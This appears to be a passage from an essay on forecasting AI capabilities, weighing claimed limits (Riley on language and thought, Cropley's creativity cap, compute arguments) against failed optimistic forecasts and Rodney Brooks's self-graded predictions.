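The letter's claim is untested. It would be testable if the letter named work that needs human-level intelligence but no hands, such as running a small company by email for a year, and predicted that no system without a body will do it as well as a competent person before, say, 2035. If even perfect results wouldn't count against the claim, the letter would put no limit on what AI can do. The wiki's account seems closer to this second reading, because it describes a concern that AI's output may become indistinguishable from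 the output of real thinking.

### Riley on language and thought

Benjamin Riley, founder of the consultancy Cognitive Resonance, argued in "Large Language Mistake" (The Verge, November 2025) that the AI industry has confused language with intelligence. Landymore's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says* reports that Riley's evidence came from neuroscience. Brain scans show that people use different regions for language and for mathematics. Patients who have lost their language can still solve mathematical problems, follow nonverbal instructions and understand other people's emotions. Riley concluded that language models copy how people communicate but not how they think, "no matter how many data centers we build."

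According to the blogger rollofthedice2 in *The Larger Language Mistake*, LeCun praised the essay and a federal district court cited it within days.

The neuroscience showing that people can think without language is sound, as far as anyone knows. But Riley's argument needs the claim that a system can't learn to think *from* language, and no brain scan bears on that. A stranger can learn a lot about a city from a map, even though people can find their way around without one. As rollofthedice2 points out, the paper by Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues that Riley relied on says language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought, so a system that studied language could pick up some of the structure of that thought. Lupyan and colleagues (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, go further and suggest that language could be a key ingredient in creating human-like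 intelligence.

Riley has a better point about *tacit knowledge*, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for things we know how to do but can't easily explain, such as riding a bike. rollofthedice2 replies that a detailed enough description lets a reader infer what riding involves. That may be true, but nobody has learned to ride a bike from a description. This is a stronger reason to expect slow progress in robotics than in mathematics or law.

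The training method had also changed before Riley wrote. In a passage that beSpacific's *Large language mistake* reprints, he described chatbots as systems that find correlations between words and use them to predict what comes next. By then, developers had spent about a year supplementing text prediction with trial-and-error training on problems with checkable answers.

Riley's most testable claim, made near the end, is that a language model can only remix what people have already written and so will be "forever trapped in the vocabulary we've encoded in our data." He argued that people, by contrast, create knowledge when they grow dissatisfied with the metaphors they have.

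Riley could still call AI's mathematical results in 2026 remixing, so they don't refute him as easily as one might expect. Schneier's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) sorts the year's results into two groups. Some are counterexamples, such as the one that disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which was hard to find among a vast number of possibilities but quick to check. Others apply known techniques to problems where experts hadn't known of them or hadn't thought to use them. Such results are now cheap to produce. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten advances on long-standing problems, which one of its models had found for about $2,000 in total at the company's prices, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*.

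If building on earlier ideas counts as remixing, Riley would have trouble finding a human who does anything else. rollofthedice2 lists what Einstein drew on for relativity, including Mach's ideas about frames of reference, Maxwell's electromagnetism and the work of Lorentz and Poincaré. If relativity was a remix, remixing can produce advances that great, and Riley's limit rules out little. Otherwise, he should be able to say what made relativity different and what a machine would have to produce to match it.

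Two tests would be reasonable. One is whether, by 2030 or so, mathematicians or scientists adopt, name and teach a concept that a model introduced. The other is to train a model only on text written before 1905 and see whether it arrives at relativity. Success would refute the argument, but failure would mean little, because far less text survives from before 1905 than today's models train on.

Riley has since claimed less. Answering his critics, he wrote that his "stake in the ground" was only that more linguistic data won't be enough to deliver omniscient robots, which hardly anyone would dispute. In *We Need the Friction of Existence*, an interview with Baránek (2026), he still called the output of language models "an average of human thought", but he allowed that a system that turns plain language into computer code might do more than any one person could with a computer. His claim about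 vocabulary is untested.

### A cap on creativity

Landymore's article also quotes a claim that is much easier to check. David Cropley, an engineering professor at the University of South Australia, said that the creativity of language models can't rise above that of an average human, and can never reach professional standards "under current design principles".

Cropley derived this from a formula that defines creativity as novelty multiplied by effectiveness. If the model gives a next word the probability *p*, he treats the word as effective to degree *p* and novel to degree 1 − *p*, so a more surprising word counts as more novel but less effective. The product *p*(1 − *p*) reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is one half, and he places that score at the boundary between amateur and professional work.

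The weak step is the link between probability and novelty. A model computes the probability *p* after reading everything before that point, including its own reasoning. An idea can be the most likely next step at the end of a long chain of thought and still astonish people who haven't followed it, as Claude's suggestion about theta lifts astonished Alpöge.

The evidence is also against the cap. In a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, readers with a creative writing degree preferred passages by models trained on individual authors' work to passages by fellow graduates. The AI passages show that a model can write at a professional level, which Cropley had said was out of reach. They imitated famous authors, so they don't show that a model can invent a style.

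### Missed deadlines on the other side

Optimistic predictions about AI have a record at least as bad as that of the "nevers", so a long list of failed "nevers" is not a good reason to believe the next optimistic announcement. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. In May 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

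Car companies' forecasts did worse. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none came true, even late. Laplace's rule gives the next such promise a (0 + 1)/(18 + 2), or 5%, chance of being kept on time. This figure, too, needs correcting for selection, since Brooks picked the forecasts, and for his definition of driverless, which excludes cars that a person sometimes helps from a control room.

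Wikipedia has a list of Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving Teslas. In 2019 he said more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla's service in Austin started with 30 cars, each with a safety person, and in October 2025 Musk announced 500 cars by the end of the year. Brooks reports that by November the plan was to double the fleet.

Most of the failed "nevers" were about whether a machine could do something at all, while most of these promises were about when a product would be in general use, which can be decades later. In his January 2018 post, Brooks recalls that a van built by Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich drove itself 20 kilometres along a public freeway in 1987, at 90 kilometres an hour. Paying passengers could not ride in a car with nobody at the wheel until more than thirty years later.

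Those cars still run into situations their makers didn't plan for. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The software could treat these as four-way stops, but it sometimes sent staff a request to confirm, and the requests piled up faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited and blocked intersections.

A reader can consistently expect that machines will eventually do most of what critics have ruled out and that most launch dates will slip. Brooks made a similar point in 2017 by quoting the futurist Roy Amara, who said that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

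Optimists also make claims that nothing could refute. Brooks complained that people who warned him about superhuman AI described it as having unlimited powers, like magic, and answered every doubt by saying he hadn't grasped how powerful it would be. Asking what result would refute a claim, and by when, is just as useful with optimists.

### A sceptic who can be checked

Brooks is the best model for doubting AI in public. On 1 January 2018 he published a table of predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. He predicted that each event would happen no earlier than a certain year, by a certain year, or not in his lifetime, meaning not before 2050. He doesn't alter the original wording, and he marks each prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He left out a prediction that Bitcoin, then above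 $12,000, would fall to $200, because he knew nothing about currency prices.

In the middle of 2026, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settled seven more predictions early, which leaves nineteen open. These are some of the original ones:

| Prediction of January 2018 | Date | What had happened by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The next big thing in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, 2023 |
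| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a big US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo ran something very like this by the end of 2024 |
| A conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context | Lab 2023, product 2025 | Not achieved, in his judgement |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | None |
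| Skilled robot hands in general use | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| A robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |

A "not before" prediction counts as correct however late the technology arrives, even if the forecaster expected it much sooner. Brooks acknowledges this about his electric car prediction, whose date sounded cautious but now looks wildly optimistic to him. Predictions that give both an earliest and a latest date show more about what the forecaster expects, and the table would be better with more of them.

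The bigger problem is that Brooks grades himself, as Kurzweil did. He concedes that Waymo's service looks and feels like the one he expected in 2032 or later, but says it doesn't quite count, because remote staff advise the cars and gig workers come out to shut doors that passengers leave open. He has a point, since in 2018 everyone took "driverless" to mean no human help, but this is also the old reply that the machine didn't really do the task. To his credit, he then made it easier to disprove another of his predictions, that no such service would reach 50 big US cities before 2028, by agreeing to count cars with remote helpers.

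He may have judged his prediction about conversation too harshly. In 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory of earlier chats, and an outside grader might have called the prediction roughly right.

His newer predictions are less precise. In 2025 he wrote that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands beyond 2036. It would be much better to name a few jobs, such as fastening a child's coat, and predict how fast a robot will do them.

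### Limits that still deserve weight

Proofs deserve the most weight if they cover the task in question. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is one exactly stated task, but an argument that merely mentions Turing or Gödel doesn't have the same certainty.

Physical limits are nearly as firm, but engineers can often get around them. Light needs about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the world, so a car in California that relied on a computer in the Indian Ocean would need at least 134 milliseconds to start braking. Engineers can avoid that delay by putting the computer in the car. The weight of walking robots is harder to get around. A robot heavy enough to hold up a frail person getting out of bed is also heavy enough to hurt that person if it falls. Brooks explains that makers who switched to light robots ended up with machines too weak for the job. More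 training data won't change a robot's weight, although a different body might.

A claim that AGI would take too much computing power should include an estimate of how much it would take. The cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest argue that machine learning can never produce AGI, because humanity would run out of natural resources long before it had enough computing power. Van Rooij told ScienceBlog that people can bring up something they heard fifteen minutes ago or half a lifetime ago whenever a conversation calls for it, and that a machine would need to do the same. They rely on a mathematical result that learning to behave like a person from examples is intractable in general, meaning that the computing required grows explosively with the size of the problem. Such results usually concern the hardest cases, and nobody has shown that everyday conversation is one of them. Present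 prices are a poor guide to future ones. o3's best score on Chollet's puzzles cost more than $20,000 a puzzle in December 2024, and a year later Poetiq solved most of a harder set for under $8 each.

That leaves deficits that people have measured, or at least watched closely, and that aren't shrinking. Robot hands are the clearest example. In 2018 Brooks wrote that the hands in wide use had not improved in 40 years. Since then suction grippers have become much better at picking objects out of a jumbled pile, but hands with fingers have improved very slowly, and learning methods haven't sped that up. He also wrote that nobody had shown a robot that could navigate a cluttered home with even a single step. One of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, so he knows how messy homes are.

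A lack of progress on a task is good evidence about the next few years but much weaker evidence that the task will never be solved. Language models barely improved on ARC-AGI-1 for five years, and anyone who expected this to continue in the autumn of 2024 would have been badly surprised by o3 in December. Robot hands could improve just as suddenly if somebody finds a better design or a better source of training data. Until then, it is reasonable to doubt a company that promises a robot housekeeper by 2030.
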